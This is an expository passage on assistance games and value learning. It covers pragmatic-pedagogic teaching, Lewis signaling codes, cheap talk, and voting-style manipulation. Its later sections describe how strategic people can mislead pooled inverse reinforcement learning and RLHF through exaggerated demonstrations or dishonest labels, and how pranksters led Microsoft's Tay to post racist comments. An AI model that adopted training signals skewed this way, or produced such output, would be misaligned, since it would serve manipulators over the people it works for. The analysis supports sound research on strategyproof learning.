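A literal person makes two paperclips if θ is above 1/2 and two staples if it is below. In the derivation, she makes one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2. A literal learner that sees two paperclips concludes that θ is between 1/2 and 1, with a mean of 3/4. Because the reward is linear in θ and no more evidence is coming, the learner can act as if θ were exactly 3/4. Ninety paperclips are then worth 67.5, while 50 of each are worth 50 whatever θ is, so it makes the paperclips. Likewise, it makes 90 staples after seeing two staples. If it sees one of each, it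 concludes that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each, since 90 of either item would be worth only 45.

Now suppose the person knows how the robot will respond. Her choice settles what both of them make:

| Person makes | Robot then makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (90, 0) | 92θ | 50.6 |
| (1, 1) | (50, 50) | 51 | 51 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 90) | 92(1 − θ) | 41.4 |

Making one of each is better than making two paperclips when 51 is more than 92θ, or when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). It is better than making two staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). Between those values, she makes one of each. At θ = 0.55, her own output is worth 1 instead of the 1.1 she would get from two paperclips, so she gives up 0.1 to signal. But the robot's output is then worth 50 instead of 49.5, a gain of 0.5.

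The robot has no reason to change its responses once it realizes what she is doing. If she makes one of each, it now learns only that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, and the mean of that range is still 1/2. If she makes two paperclips, the mean rises from 0.75 to about 0.78, and making 90 paperclips is still best. Each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's, so this is an equilibrium.

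It is also a case of partial pooling, because there are infinitely many possible goals and only three messages. The pooling does almost no harm here, since the robot has only three possible actions. A robot that knew θ exactly would make 50 of each whenever θ was between 4/9 and 5/9. The person signals for 50 of each over a range that is narrower by about 0.001 at each end, where the robot's gain would be smaller than the reward she gives up by signaling. Someone with θ = 0.9 sends the same message as someone with θ = 0.6, and neither has any reason to correct the robot, which makes 90 paperclips for both. With a fixed κ, a person might give up reward to correct the robot's belief about θ even though the correction would not change what the robot does.

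Teaching helps only slightly in this example. It raises the total reward, averaged over all values of θ, from 69 to about 69.3. The literal choice is already best for most values, and the gain never exceeds 5.

### Expert demonstrations

Many learning methods assume a literal demonstrator, whom Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an expert. Inverse reinforcement learning is the best response to the expert, but the office example proves that in some games the expert's behavior is not the best response to inverse reinforcement learning. In those games, a person who understands the robot will stop behaving as the robot assumes.

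The theorem shows that such games exist, but not that they are common or that the loss from an expert demonstration is large. When each goal has a different best action, an expert may also be the best teacher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still sensibly conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, even when doing so earns less reward.

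They also ran a simulation of robot navigation, in which the effect was much larger. A program played the person and steered a robot around a grid, starting in the middle, for the first half of the time steps. The robot then took over and tried to earn as much reward as possible. The reward at each square was a weighted sum of features, each measuring closeness to a particular point on the map. The robot knew where the points were but not the weights, which could be positive or negative. It inferred them by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the person chooses among whole paths in a noisily rational way.

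The researchers compared two ways of demonstrating. The expert maximized reward during the demonstration. The teacher picked the path with the highest value of

reward of the path − η × (distance between the path's features and the target features)²

The target features are the totals the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true weights. The parameter η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to match them, and the researchers tuned it beforehand. The rule approximates the best response, which would have taken too much computation to find. In one map with two areas of high reward, the teacher visited both. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned where the maximum was but little else.

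Each kind of demonstrator faced the same 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, with either three or ten features. The main measure was regret, the reward that the robot lost by acting on its estimate of the weights instead of the true ones. The researchers also measured the error in the estimated reward and how much the behavior implied by the estimated weights differed from that implied by the true weights (the KL divergence). Lower values are better on all three measures.

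| Measure | Expert, 3 features | Teacher, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Teacher, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Error in reward | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Teaching did significantly better on every measure. With ten features, it reduced regret by almost three quarters but reduced the error in the estimated reward by only about an eighth. The robot evidently learned enough to act well without learning the reward accurately, much as the office robot did.

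The size of these gains warrants some caution. Regret covers only what the robot did after taking over, so the table leaves out any reward the teacher gave up during the demonstration. The teacher also knew exactly which algorithm the robot used, which few people would know.

Regret also depended on how much noise the robot assumed in the person's choices, and it was lowest at an intermediate amount. If the robot expects the person to move at random, it learns nothing from any path. If it expects near-perfect choices, many different weights predict the same path, so the person has no way to show it which weights are right.

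### What the argument takes for granted

The case for teaching assumes that the person and the learner share a payoff. In economics, an employer has to design incentives because employees have wishes of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an artificial agent has no such wishes, so any conflict arises because it doesn't know what the person wants. That holds only if its builders gave it no other purpose. A navigation app that earned money by sending drivers past certain shops would not be playing an assistance game with them. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that the assumption also fails when one robot serves several people with different goals, who may then have reason to mislead it.

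Both players must also know the prior, and it must include the true goal. Hadfield-Menell's thesis analyzes a related problem in which a robot decides whether to follow a person's orders. If the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot never entirely stops making mistakes, however many orders it sees.

A learner whose prior includes the true goal can still get the goal wrong if the prior favors another one too strongly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, one of which is an L. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person will place the third and the robot the fourth. A block on top suits only the L, while a block at the side suits both shapes. A literal learner expects someone who wants the L to choose the side half the time, so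 a side block only doubles the odds of the other shape. If the robot began by giving the other shape a probability of 0.3, it now gives it 0.46 and finishes the L. When the robot's initial probability for the L is above 2/3, it will finish the L wherever the person places her block.

A pragmatic learner avoids the trap because it expects a person who wants the L to signal this by building upward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning, in which the person chooses her best reply to a literal learner and the robot chooses its best reply to that person, reaches an optimal equilibrium in one class of games. In these games, the players can independently match each goal with its own action. Other assistance games remain intractable in general. The solution removes the dependence on the prior only by relying more heavily on the person, who has to be teaching.

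Whether people can teach this way is partly an empirical question, because a teacher has to predict how the learner will respond. Malik and colleagues' method allows for a person who makes mistakes, but her choices must still depend on what the robot will do next. In their simulations with four recipes, the simulated person and the robot made the right dish more than 90 percent of the time when she taught, even if she made mistakes. When she acted as if alone, they succeeded about 70 percent of the time if she was rational and about 40 percent if she made mistakes.

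They also ran a pilot study with 12 people, 10 of whom had technical backgrounds. Each person worked with a robot that expected to be taught and one that didn't, and knew which was which. The robot that expected teaching did only marginally better overall (p = 0.08), with a clear advantage only when there were five possible recipes, but 10 of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved much the same with both robots, and one said that with either robot she chose ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". These results give some support to the idea that people teach, though the task took only two steps and the researchers call the study very preliminary.

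Work on larger games has tended to drop the requirement that the person respond to the robot. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains a model of the person by imitation, holds it fixed and searches for the assistant's best response. Such a model can reproduce any teaching in its training data, but it will not produce new signals adapted to the assistant.

The definition also assumes that the person knows her own goal. Hadfield-Menell imagines someone who has a drink every morning and doesn't yet know whether she prefers coffee or tea. She gets a reward of 1 from the drink she prefers and 0 from the other, minus 0.1 if she makes it herself. A robot that watches her first choice and copies it forever will give her an average of 0.5 a day, because that choice was a guess. If the robot did nothing, she would find out which she prefers and soon be getting 0.9 a day. The robot would do better still by making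 drinks for her while she learns, then watching what she picks.

The last premise is that the players agree on their strategies before the person sees her goal. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen, the person may want a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). In their solution, she makes tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich, even though waiting prepares no food. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives another rule for the same recipes, in which the person makes bread to show that she wants a sandwich. Either rule works if the robot expects it, and the rules of the game don't determine which one the players should use.

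Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that finding an optimal pair of strategies is not the same as "solving" the game, because it assumes somebody can program both players, which is "clearly infeasible in reality". They left open how two independent players might arrive at strategies that fit together.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer for games repeated many times. In each round, the person sees a goal, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant then responds, and both see the reward. The person's algorithm plans for both players but rarely changes its plan, which gives the assistant time to adapt. Over many rounds, the pair earns at least about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee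 a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

That improves on assuming the coordination problem is already solved, but the person must follow an algorithm and the assistant must see the reward after every round. Learning a code from scratch is also slow. Halving the average shortfall from the 63 percent mark takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the players start with a shared table that translates sequences of the person's actions into strategies for the assistant.

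## Separating and pooling when person and learner want the same thing

A person and a robot who want exactly the same thing can still misunderstand each other, because a shared goal doesn't determine what an action means. The philosopher David Lewis studied this problem in 1969 with a game in which signals start out meaningless. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, describes the basic version, in which every situation has one correct response and both players earn the same payoff.

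Suppose a person wants coffee, tea or water, each equally often, and has a red, a blue and a yellow button. A robot sees which button she presses and brings one drink. Both earn 1 if it is the drink she wanted and 0 if it isn't. She could press red for coffee, blue for tea and yellow for water. If the robot reads the buttons the same way, it always brings the right drink. Lewis called a perfect match like this a signaling system.

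Any rearrangement of the colors works just as well, so there are six perfect codes (3 × 2 × 1). Shearer notes in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* that N goals and N signals allow N! perfect codes, which makes 24 for four goals and 40,320 for eight.

Having six good codes helps little if the players choose separately. If each picks one of the six at random, they pick the same code a sixth of the time. Their codes agree on exactly one drink half the time and on none a third of the time. On average, the robot brings the right drink one time in three, which is no better than if it ignored the buttons.

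The game also has pooling equilibria. Suppose she always presses red and the robot always brings coffee. If she presses blue for tea, she still gets coffee. If the robot starts answering blue with tea, nothing changes because she never presses blue, so both would have to change at once for blue to get her tea.

In a partial pooling equilibrium, she might press red for coffee and blue for either tea or water, while the robot brings coffee when she presses red and water when she presses any other button. The robot is then right two times in three, and she never presses yellow. The intuitive criterion ruled out pooling in the park, but it doesn't here, because pressing yellow carries no penalty whichever drink she wants. A robot might reason further that only someone who wants tea could gain by pressing an unused button, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't require this reasoning.

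Skyrms points out that signaling systems are the only strict equilibria of this game, meaning that anyone who departs from one while the other player doesn't change does worse. In the partial pooling pattern, the person could start pressing yellow for both tea and water and lose nothing.

### What picks out a code

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives a smaller example. A person presses a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. Matching the colors feels natural, but swapping them is also an equilibrium. If she expects the robot to respond to the blue button with the red object, she should press blue when she wants the red one.

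People usually settle such cases by picking whatever stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called these choices focal points, and *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as standing out for reasons that payoffs alone don't explain. Noon is a focal point for two people who forgot to agree on a time to meet. Red, blue and yellow have no obvious link to coffee, tea and water, so brown, green and blue buttons would have been better.

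Most actions a reward learner observes are also part of a task, which gives them some meaning before anyone agrees on a code. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) has an example with the same structure as the park, in which one piece of evidence fits two hypotheses and another fits only one of them. A cooperative teacher saves the ambiguous evidence for the hypothesis that has no other evidence, and a cooperative learner expects this. In the park, a literal learner seeing the walker on the pavement gave "fine" a probability of 1/3, and a pragmatic learner gave it 1/5. If the walker and the robot keep adjusting to each other in the same way, the probability falls to 1/7, then 1/9, and so on toward zero, which leads to the separating code.

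*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (2017) proves when this back-and-forth ends in perfect communication. The table of which signals fit which goals must be triangular, possibly after reordering its rows and columns. When there are as many signals as goals, this means there is exactly one way to give every goal its own signal that fits it. In the park, only the pavement fits "forbidden", which leaves the grass for "fine". The buttons don't meet this condition because every button fits every drink, so the process never starts.

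Both players need to start with the same table and prior. In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) prove that if the back-and-forth runs to its end, small differences between the players' starting points change the result only slightly. They add that models that stop after a step or two, as most in robotics do, are much more sensitive to one player's misjudgment of the other.

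Task value makes a sensible code easier to find but doesn't rule out silly ones. In the parcel game, walkers who think the grass is fine could keep to the pavement, and those who think it is forbidden could trample it as a warning. The robot would then cut across the grass after seeing someone on the pavement. A walker who thinks the grass is forbidden does 2 units of damage by giving the warning, but if she kept to the pavement, the robot would do the same amount. She has nothing to gain by switching, and neither does anyone else, so this is an equilibrium. Skyrms finds something similar in a game where each signal carries a penalty only in the "wrong" situation. These penalties eliminate pooling, but the code that always uses the penalized signal remains a strict equilibrium.

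### More goals than actions

If the yellow button breaks, a single press of one of the two remaining buttons can't distinguish three drinks. The robot responds to each button with one drink, so it can serve at most two of the three, and if she wants each equally often, it will be right at most two times in three. If she wants coffee 60 percent of the time and tea and water 20 percent each, the best code covers coffee and one of the others, and the robot is right 80 percent of the time.

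Pooling does less harm when the robot would do much the same thing for all the pooled goals. This is why three messages were almost enough in the office example, even though there were infinitely many goals. A person who can act more than once also has more signals available. With two buttons, she can send four different messages by pressing twice, which is more than enough for three drinks if she doesn't mind the delay.

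A code can even be easier to find when there are fewer signals than goals. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, simulated players who learned by trial and error. With three goals and two signals, they came close to the best possible success rate in all 200 runs. With three goals and three signals, they failed to find a perfect code in 12 percent of runs, probably because players with more signals have more ways to waste one.

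### Solving for choice and interpretation together

In an assistance game, the person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how she chooses. Fisac and colleagues look for a pair of rules that fit each other, which they call a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(action, goal))

new belief in goal ∝ P(action | goal) × old belief in goal

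Here Q is the total reward the pair can expect if she takes that action, given her goal, the state of the task, the robot's current belief and the robot's current move. The number β is her rationality, the inverse of the temperature in the noisily rational choice rule. Unlike in IRL, Q includes the effect of her action on what the robot will do later. The robot picks the action with the highest expected value under its belief.

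The two rules are circular because Q depends on the new belief, which depends on her choice rule, which depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues deal with this by working backward from the last move. There, Q is just the immediate reward, because the robot has no later actions for its new belief to affect. On the move before that, the value of every possible later situation is already known, so they look for a choice rule and a belief update that are consistent with each other. They repeat this for every state and belief, one move earlier each time, until they reach the start. They assume that the person can infer the robot's belief from its behavior, and they treat her errors as part of the noise in her choices.

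This procedure doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Suppose the right object is worth 1 unit in the two-button example and β is 5. A person who expects the robot to match colors presses the matching button 99.3 percent of the time, so matching colors is the robot's best response. The reversed code, in which each button stands for the other color, is just as stable. So is a robot that ignores the buttons, because the person then presses them at random and the robot has no reason to pay attention to them. Fisac and colleagues cite evidence that people are good at finding equilibria of this kind, but leave the choice among several equilibria as an open problem.

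One test of the method used a simulated kitchen. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toast and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toast. The person and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. In one example, the person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing she wants salad. On the second turn, she waits. A robot using standard IRL assumes she acts as if it already knew her goal, and it never works out that she wants soup. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach at that point, so it makes the soup.

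The person acts the same way with both robots, so the whole difference comes from how the robots interpret those actions. The person's path mattered more with the human observers in Ho and colleagues' tile task.

With four recipes and a robot that starts out thinking all of them equally likely, the pairs cooked the right meal this often:

| Person's rationality | Standard IRL | Pragmatic-pedagogic |
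|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Fully rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, the person's choices are so noisy that neither robot can learn much from them. At β = 2.5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair does about as well as a fully rational person paired with an IRL robot. But the simulated person follows exactly the choice rule that the robot assumes, and the two have settled on the same equilibrium in advance. The 97 percent is therefore what a pair could achieve once it had agreed on a code.

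### A belief that no action can correct

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work out exactly when a literal learner gets stuck in their block task. The person and then the robot each add one block to a stack of two. The L shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order, while the other shape needs both at the side. Each placement earns 1 if it is correct and loses 1 if it is wrong.

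Let b be the robot's initial probability for the other shape. Since a literal person who wants the L puts her block at the side only half the time, a side block raises this probability to

b ÷ (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

If b is 1/4, this comes to 0.4. The robot still considers the L more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the L. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the L and finishes it with a side block. If she wants the other shape, the pair scores 0 instead of 2 either way, and the same holds whenever b is below 1/3.

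This is the highest possible value, because the formula already assumes that she never makes a mistake. A literal learner cannot become certain of one goal when the action it observes is also among the best for another. A second side block from her, with the same odds, would raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.57, but by then no blocks would be left to place.

A pragmatic robot can get past this ceiling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that pragmatic reasoning solves the problem completely when separation is free, which requires two conditions:

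- When the person plans around a literal robot's response, no action is best for more than one goal.
- Every action that identifies a goal in this way lets the pair go on to earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

The block task meets both conditions. Someone who wants the other shape starts at the side, someone who wants the L starts on top, and each can still earn the full 2 points. The park example does too, because a walker who thinks the grass is fine loses nothing by crossing it. The office example doesn't, because a person with θ = 0.55 gives up 0.1 to be understood.

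Under these conditions, the person's action identifies her goal after a single round of best replies, and the pair gets the same reward as it would with no uncertainty. No pair of strategies could do better, so neither player has reason to switch. Checking whether a game qualifies takes time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has, far less than solving a general assistance game takes.

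The literal person serves as the focal point. Both players can work out from the task what someone acting alone would do, which gives them a common starting point. This starting point doesn't help with the colored buttons, because a literal person has no reason to prefer any of them.

The theorem is about people who choose almost perfectly, and the block task shows why this matters. If b is 1/4, the literal robot's best guess is the L wherever the person puts her block. If the robot always acted on that guess, someone who wants the L would have no reason to start on top. She prefers the top only because the model adds some noise to the robot's own choices. The robot makes fewer mistakes after a top block, when it is certain of the L, than after a side block, when it gives the L a probability of only 0.6.

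If the literal robot's β is 1, it spoils the L about 12 percent of the time after a top block and 40 percent after a side block, so starting on top is worth 0.56 more to someone who wants the L. If her β is 5, she starts on top 94 percent of the time, and a side block raises the pragmatic robot's probability for the other shape from 0.25 to 0.86. If the literal robot's β is 10 instead, it seldom spoils the L, and the advantage of starting on top shrinks to 0.04. With her β still at 5, she then chooses almost at random, and a side block raises the probability only to 0.29. Her β would have to be about 31 for a side block to raise it above 0.5.

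In general, when b is below 1/3, her rationality has to grow exponentially with the decisiveness of the literal robot she imagines. When b is above 1/3, a side block would lead even a literal robot to build the other shape, so someone who wants the L has a solid reason to start on top. The reasoning is therefore most fragile when the literal learner fails. A designer can include a noisy literal robot in the calculation, as the published algorithm does, but cannot make people weigh their options as finely as the theorem assumes.

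Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even when its model of them is wrong, but they tested the claim only by calculation on this one example. They also leave open what happens when one action is best for several goals, which is unavoidable when goals outnumber actions.

### Which equilibria simple learners reach

Players who don't reason about each other might still arrive at a code by repeating whatever has worked. Barrett's simulated players do this with urns. In the drinks example, the person has an urn for each drink, which starts with one ball for each button. The robot has an urn for each button, which starts with one ball for each drink. She draws a ball from the urn for the drink she wants and presses the button marked on it. The robot draws a ball from that button's urn and brings the drink marked on it. They put the balls back, and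 if the drink was right, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from.

With two equally likely goals and two signals, this process almost surely leads to a perfect code, as Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009. With more goals, it can get stuck. Barrett found that after a million rounds, 9.6 percent of runs with three goals had failed to reach 80 percent success, along with 21.9 percent of runs with four goals and 59.4 percent with eight. The players always did better than chance, and in the failed runs with three goals they succeeded about 2/3 of the time. In one of these runs, two signals both meant the first goal, and the third signal stood for the other two.

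Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) prove in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that these failures can persist however long the simulations run. The pair's expected payoff rises on average and converges, but the pair may settle on a code in which some goals have several signals and some signals stand for several goals. Shearer traces the problem to the urns. When the person wants tea, she consults only the tea urn, so nothing stops her from adopting a button that already means water.

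In Shearer's alternative, the person considers the buttons in a fixed order and accepts or rejects each one based on how often it has worked for this drink compared with the others. The robot goes through the drinks in the same way. Shearer proves that this almost surely leads to a perfect code for any number of goals, however common or rare each one is. Different runs end in different codes, and a rare goal takes longer to get its signal.

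The simpler urn learners have serious trouble when some goals are more common than others. When Barrett made one of three goals come up 80 percent of the time, none of 100 runs reached a perfect code, and 37 did no better than a robot that always served the common goal. At 50 percent, 42 runs reached a perfect code. Skyrms reports that in a model where successful strategies spread through a population, pooling can persist even with only two goals if one is much more common. This matters for reward learning because people seldom want different things equally often, and a robot that is usually right to bring coffee gets little practice at recognizing a request for water.

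More sophisticated learners have been more reliable in small games. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that two standard methods, which adjust strategies step by step in whatever direction improves the payoff, converge to any strict separating equilibrium if they start close enough to it. In a simulated game with two goals and two mirror-image codes, all four of their algorithms always reached one of the codes, usually within ten rounds of updates. The random starting point determined which one. But the kind of partial pooling that urn learners get stuck in requires at least three goals, and the paper's tests with four goals used only games with a single equilibrium. These tests therefore provide little evidence about how the algorithms would perform in a game with 24 perfect codes and many imperfect ones.

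Learning a code also takes time and feedback. Nearly a third of Barrett's runs with four goals were still below 80 percent success after 10,000 rounds, and a person who pressed ten buttons a day would need more than two and a half years to complete that many rounds. The robot in an assistance game also doesn't get the feedback that urn learners get after every round on whether the robot's response was right.

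People learn to signal much faster than standard urn learners, which treat every combination of parts as a new signal. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) cites experiments in which participants quickly converged on signals with reusable parts, such as one part for a color and another for a shape, and could then interpret combinations they hadn't seen before.

A robot can also teach a person the convention it uses to interpret her signals. *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022) considers people who steer a robot with a joystick. The usual convention is to point the joystick straight at the target, but other conventions may convey the target with no more effort. The robot chooses one and has to teach it to the person while they work together, because it can't interpret her movements correctly until she knows the convention.

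## Free signals and honesty when interests differ

The colored buttons could carry a perfect code because the person and the robot shared the goal of getting her the right drink. Suppose instead that a gardener rents a heated greenhouse, and a controller sets the temperature after she enters how warm her plants need it to be. The owner pays for the fuel and has programmed the controller to economize. Even with full information about her plants, it would keep them one degree cooler than she would like. She can enter any number without effort or expense, and the controller can't check it. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

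If the controller took her answer literally, she would add a degree to it. If the controller subtracted a degree to correct for this, she would add two, and so on until she reached the top of the dial. So no equilibrium can separate every possible goal. As with the buttons, there is always an equilibrium in which the controller ignores her.

### How much free talk can convey

Free signals can still carry some information when interests differ. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that in equilibrium the sender effectively reports only which interval the truth lies in.

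Let t be the temperature that a fully informed controller would choose, on a scale where 0 means 10 °C and 1 means 30 °C. The controller initially treats every value of t as equally likely. The gardener wants t + b, where the bias b is 1/20 of the scale, or one degree. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual temperature and the one it wants.

If the controller learns only that t lies in some interval, its best choice is the midpoint. A gardener exactly on the border between two intervals must find the two messages equally good, since otherwise gardeners just next to her would switch. Her favorite temperature, t + b, must then be halfway between the two midpoints. If the interval below the border has length L and the one above has length U, the halfway point is t + (U − L)/4, so

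U − L = 4b

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b, which here is 1/5. Three intervals with lengths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15 fill the scale exactly, with cut points at 2/15 and 7/15. Four intervals would need a total length of more than 1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5 = 6/5, but the scale has length 1, so there can be at most three messages.

| Message | Range of t | In degrees | Controller sets |
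|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0 to 2/15 | 10 to 12.7 °C | 11.3 °C |
| Medium | 2/15 to 7/15 | 12.7 to 19.3 °C | 16 °C |
| Warm | 7/15 to 1 | 19.3 to 30 °C | 24.7 °C |

"Cool" is the most precise message because a gardener who wants extra warmth has little reason to send it falsely. "Warm" covers more than half the scale. As the bias grows, the intervals become more unequal and fewer fit. At b = 1/4, or five degrees, the second interval would have to be longer than the first by the full length of the scale, so free talk conveys nothing.

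This hurts the gardener too. If she could commit to telling the truth, her plants would always be one degree too cool for her taste, a loss of 1. With three messages, her average loss is about 7.4, because the controller typically misses its own target by two or three degrees. She would give up the chance to exaggerate if the controller would then treat her reports as true.

### One learner, several people

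When one learner serves several people, a bias like this appears without anyone building it in. Suppose three gardeners share the greenhouse and want 17, 19 and 24 °C. The owner no longer interferes, and the controller tries to minimize the sum of their losses. With squared losses, the best temperature for the group is the average, 20 °C, which none of the three wants.

Averaging rewards exaggeration. If the gardener who wants 24 asks for 30, the temperature rises to 22. To get exactly 24, she would have to ask for 3 × 24 − (17 + 19) = 36, which is off the dial. The others can exaggerate in the opposite direction. They stop adjusting their requests at 10, 17 and 30, which average 19 °C. The middle gardener gets the 19 she wants only by asking for 17.

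This pattern is general. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, describe a theorem by Renault and Trannoy about groups that choose a point on a line by averaging their reports. If everyone's ideal is different, there is only one equilibrium, and in it at most one person reports anything other than an extreme. This is close to pooling, since gardeners who want 12 and 17 would both ask for 10. The controller learns little more than who wants it warmer than the final temperature and who wants it cooler.

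One might hope that a cleverer rule would fix this. Fickinger and colleagues show how limited the options are, using a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved about voting in 1973. In their model, each person gives demonstrations, and a rule turns all of them into a policy for the robot. People care about the reward they earn while demonstrating and about what the robot does later. A dominant strategy is a way of demonstrating that is best for a person whatever the others do. If the demonstrations carry little enough weight of their own, only two kinds of deterministic rule give everyone a dominant strategy:

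- One person chooses among the possible outcomes, as a dictator.
- Only two outcomes are possible.

Under any other deterministic rule, someone's best demonstration sometimes depends on what others show. Letting the robot choose at random helps only a little, because the rule must then be a lottery over similarly restricted rules. Honesty can become the best choice again when demonstrations matter enough to the people giving them.

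Voting dishonestly can help you when there are three options, but never when there are only two. For example, three gardeners might vote on whether to grow lettuce, tomatoes or orchids, breaking ties at random. Each gardener's values for the three crops add up to 1. If the other two vote for your second and third choices, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to you on average. Voting for your second choice makes it win, which is better for you if you value it at more than 1/3. In a follow-up paper, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that a third of all possible preferences are open to manipulation in such a vote.

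Gibbard's theorem assumes that people might have any preferences. The three gardeners sharing the greenhouse each have a single favorite temperature and are less happy the further the controller moves from it. With preferences like these, the controller can use the median of their requests, 19 °C, without giving anyone a reason to misreport. The gardener who wants 24 °C gains nothing by asking for 30 °C, because the median stays the same, and asking for less than 19 °C could only make things worse for her. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that robots in general can rely on this kind of rule, since rewards for real tasks can have several peaks. For example, the median rule would no longer guarantee honest requests if one gardener could grow lettuce at 17 °C or melons at 27 °C, but nothing at 22 °C.

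### Misleading inverse reinforcement learning

A robot that pools several people's demonstrations and runs ordinary IRL on them is, in effect, averaging. The follow-up paper works this out for rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as time spent on grass or near water. The best-fitting reward function leads the robot to behavior whose expected feature totals equal the average of the demonstrators' totals. A strategic demonstrator should therefore aim for

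N × (feature totals she wants from the robot) − (sum of the others' totals)

where N is the number of people. This is the sum that gave 36 in the greenhouse. In practice, she acts as if she likes or dislikes things more than she really does.

Fickinger and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best misleading path for pooled IRL in polynomial time. Computer scientists sometimes hope that a successful lie will be too hard to compute, but this result means that pooled IRL doesn't have that protection. The algorithm does require everyone else's demonstrations as input, and a person following a robot around a park seldom knows them.

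Their first paper had already tested the attack with two simulated people and a robot using maximum-entropy IRL, in a small gridworld whose squares had three features. The second person valued the first two features almost equally and did not value the third. When her partner cared only about the third feature, a search for her best reply found a misleading path that served her better than the honest one. When her partner cared only about the first feature, honesty was best, presumably because a robot pursuing that feature would already give her much of what she wanted. These two pairings on one grid show that standard IRL can reward misrepresentation, but not how often it does.

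Fickinger and colleagues give the real example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and within 24 hours a group of pranksters had taught it to post racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues compare the pranksters' extreme messages to exaggeration under an averaging rule. The comparison is loose, because people who wanted an offensive chatbot and sent it offensive messages were arguably showing their preferences plainly.

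### People who label a language model's outputs

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called labelers compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward function to their choices, generally using the noisily rational choice rule, and then trains the model to produce answers that score well. Labelers differ in tastes and values, but the developer uses their choices to train a single model.

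A labeler can exaggerate even when the only possible reports are "A is better" and "B is better", because a learner that assumes noisily rational choice infers how strongly she feels from how consistently she chooses. At a temperature of 1, someone who prefers formal answers by 1 unit picks them about 73 percent of the time. If she picks them 95 percent of the time, the learner infers a preference of 2.9 units. Suppose two other labelers prefer casual answers by 1 unit each and label honestly, and the learner averages the three estimates. It would choose casual answers if she were honest too, but her exaggeration makes it choose formal ones.

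Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze this kind of lying. Each labeler receives a fixed set of pairs and may label them as if she had a different reward function from her true one. A method is strategyproof if she can never expect to gain from labeling falsely, whatever labels the others give. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two recent methods designed for labelers with diverse preferences are not strategyproof. For one of them, a single strategic labeler can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, the labeler strongly disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. Someone with an unpopular political opinion might do this by always preferring answers in verse, if those answers happened to take her side.

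Standard RLHF gives labelers another reason to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews findings that it implicitly applies the Borda count, even when its designers meant to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. This voting rule scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it, added up over all voters. Suppose a labeler likes answer A best, thinks B is nearly as good and considers C terrible. If B is A's main rival, she can help A by claiming that C is better than B, which lowers B's score.

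### Rules that make honesty pay

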